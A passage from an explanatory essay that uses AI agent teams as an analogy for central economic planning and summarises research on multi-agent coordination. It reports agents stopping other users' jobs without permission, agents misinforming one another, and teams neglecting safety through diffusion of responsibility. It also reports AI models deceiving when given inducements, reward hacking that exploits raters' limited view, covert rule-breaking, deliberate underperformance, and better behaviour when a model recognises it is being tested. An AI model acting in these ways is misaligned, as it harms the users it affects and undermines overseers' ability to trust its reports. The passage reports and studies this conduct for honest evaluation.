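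As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action on the computing budget fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Total scores were usually higher when agents intervened in this way, so the interventions may have helped the group at the expense of particular users.

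Agents also misinformed one another. In the tests with meals and trips, Opus 5 teams made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58 per cent of runs, and Sonnet 5 teams in 53 per cent. Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's or show that the claims caused the poor results. Late or unread messages seem to have mattered more. When the system made agents read their messages before placing an order, 62 to 73 per cent of the runs that had failed succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 30 to 46 per cent when the runs were repeated without this change.

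These results favour central coordination, but the coordinator received every user's request directly, and the users described their needs accurately. Planners often lack this advantage. Nobody tested what would happen if a user exaggerated the urgency of a job.

A variation on the computing budget experiment more closely resembled a planner with local agents. Each user kept a separate agent, and the researchers added a leader with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the leader could start or stop jobs, while in others it could only give advice. Teams with a leader did better than teams without one in every version and at every team size. Leaders told to rank jobs by value even beat the single coordinator in groups of four and eight users. In these tests, the local agents cooperated enough for a planner to improve their results.

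A team can also fail when all its agents share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because catching 95 per cent of the 28 cases among 100 patients meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 cost only $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

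A single agent usually gave more weight to catching cases than a team of one manager and eight programmers. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did, and teams of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 about 35 points lower. The gap was 5 points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. So a model's behaviour alone, or on one team task, does not reliably predict its behaviour in another team.

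The teams could do worse than single agents without lying or disobeying. Each programmer mostly kept to its own part, so either nobody tested the finished software, or someone saw that it missed patients but treated this as another agent's problem. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. They estimated that, across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams did. The difference fell to 4 points once they accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation fit the news task less well.

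Agents that only do what they are told may not tell the planner about problems it did not ask them to look for. This weakens the compliance argument even if the agents are not selfish. Mutual reviews and group chats did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give every agent the safety requirements in writing and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any agent's work. Both studies came from an Anthropic research programme, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.

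### Training and choosing honest agents

A planner that uses AI agents can test a model many times before relying on it, and can train the model further if the planner controls it. Soviet planners could replace a manager, but they had no comparable way to test candidates or change their habits.

The large differences between models suggest that choosing carefully would help, but the best choice depends on the work. In tests by Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived 81 per cent of the time when it reported tool results under an inducement, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. In coding, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived 22 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 68 per cent. Tests without an inducement can also mislead. Grok 4.5 was one of the most honest models on long tasks until the researchers added an inducement, after which it deceived in almost every case. A planner should therefore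 test agents on the kind of work it will give them, including any temptations to deceive that the work involves.

Training agents to succeed at a task can make them less honest if their raters do not see everything they do. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) studied such agents on three tasks. Ordinary training for success pushed the deception rate to nearly 100 per cent on all three, because the agents received more reward by doing things the raters could not see. A different training method brought the rate close to zero and kept the agents good at their real tasks. In a role-playing task, agents trained this way always confessed their errors and received low scores from the automated rater. A planner that judged them by those scores would have preferred the dishonest agents.

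Honesty training has produced both large and small improvements. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before it acted. The training cut the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming, from 13 to 0.4 per cent across 26 kinds of test unlike those used in training. But models often recognised that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in normal work.

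The gains were much smaller in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which tested customer-service agents whose employers' interests conflicted with honesty. One model lied in 21 per cent of cases before honesty training and in 17 to 18 per cent afterwards. Training it to favour the business raised the rate to between 23 and 25 per cent. A short course of reinforcement learning made no clear difference. This study and the o3 study used different models, tasks and definitions of dishonesty, so the results do not show which method is better. Because the gains differed so much, a planner cannot assume that honesty training will work well on its own agents.

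A planner must also judge how far to trust its tests when the stakes are high. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged Anthropic's evidence about its own models inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

Such misalignment could do far more harm than inflated requests for spare parts, some of which a planner can tolerate. But Anthropic had trained the models itself and could study them in far more detail than most planners could study their agents.
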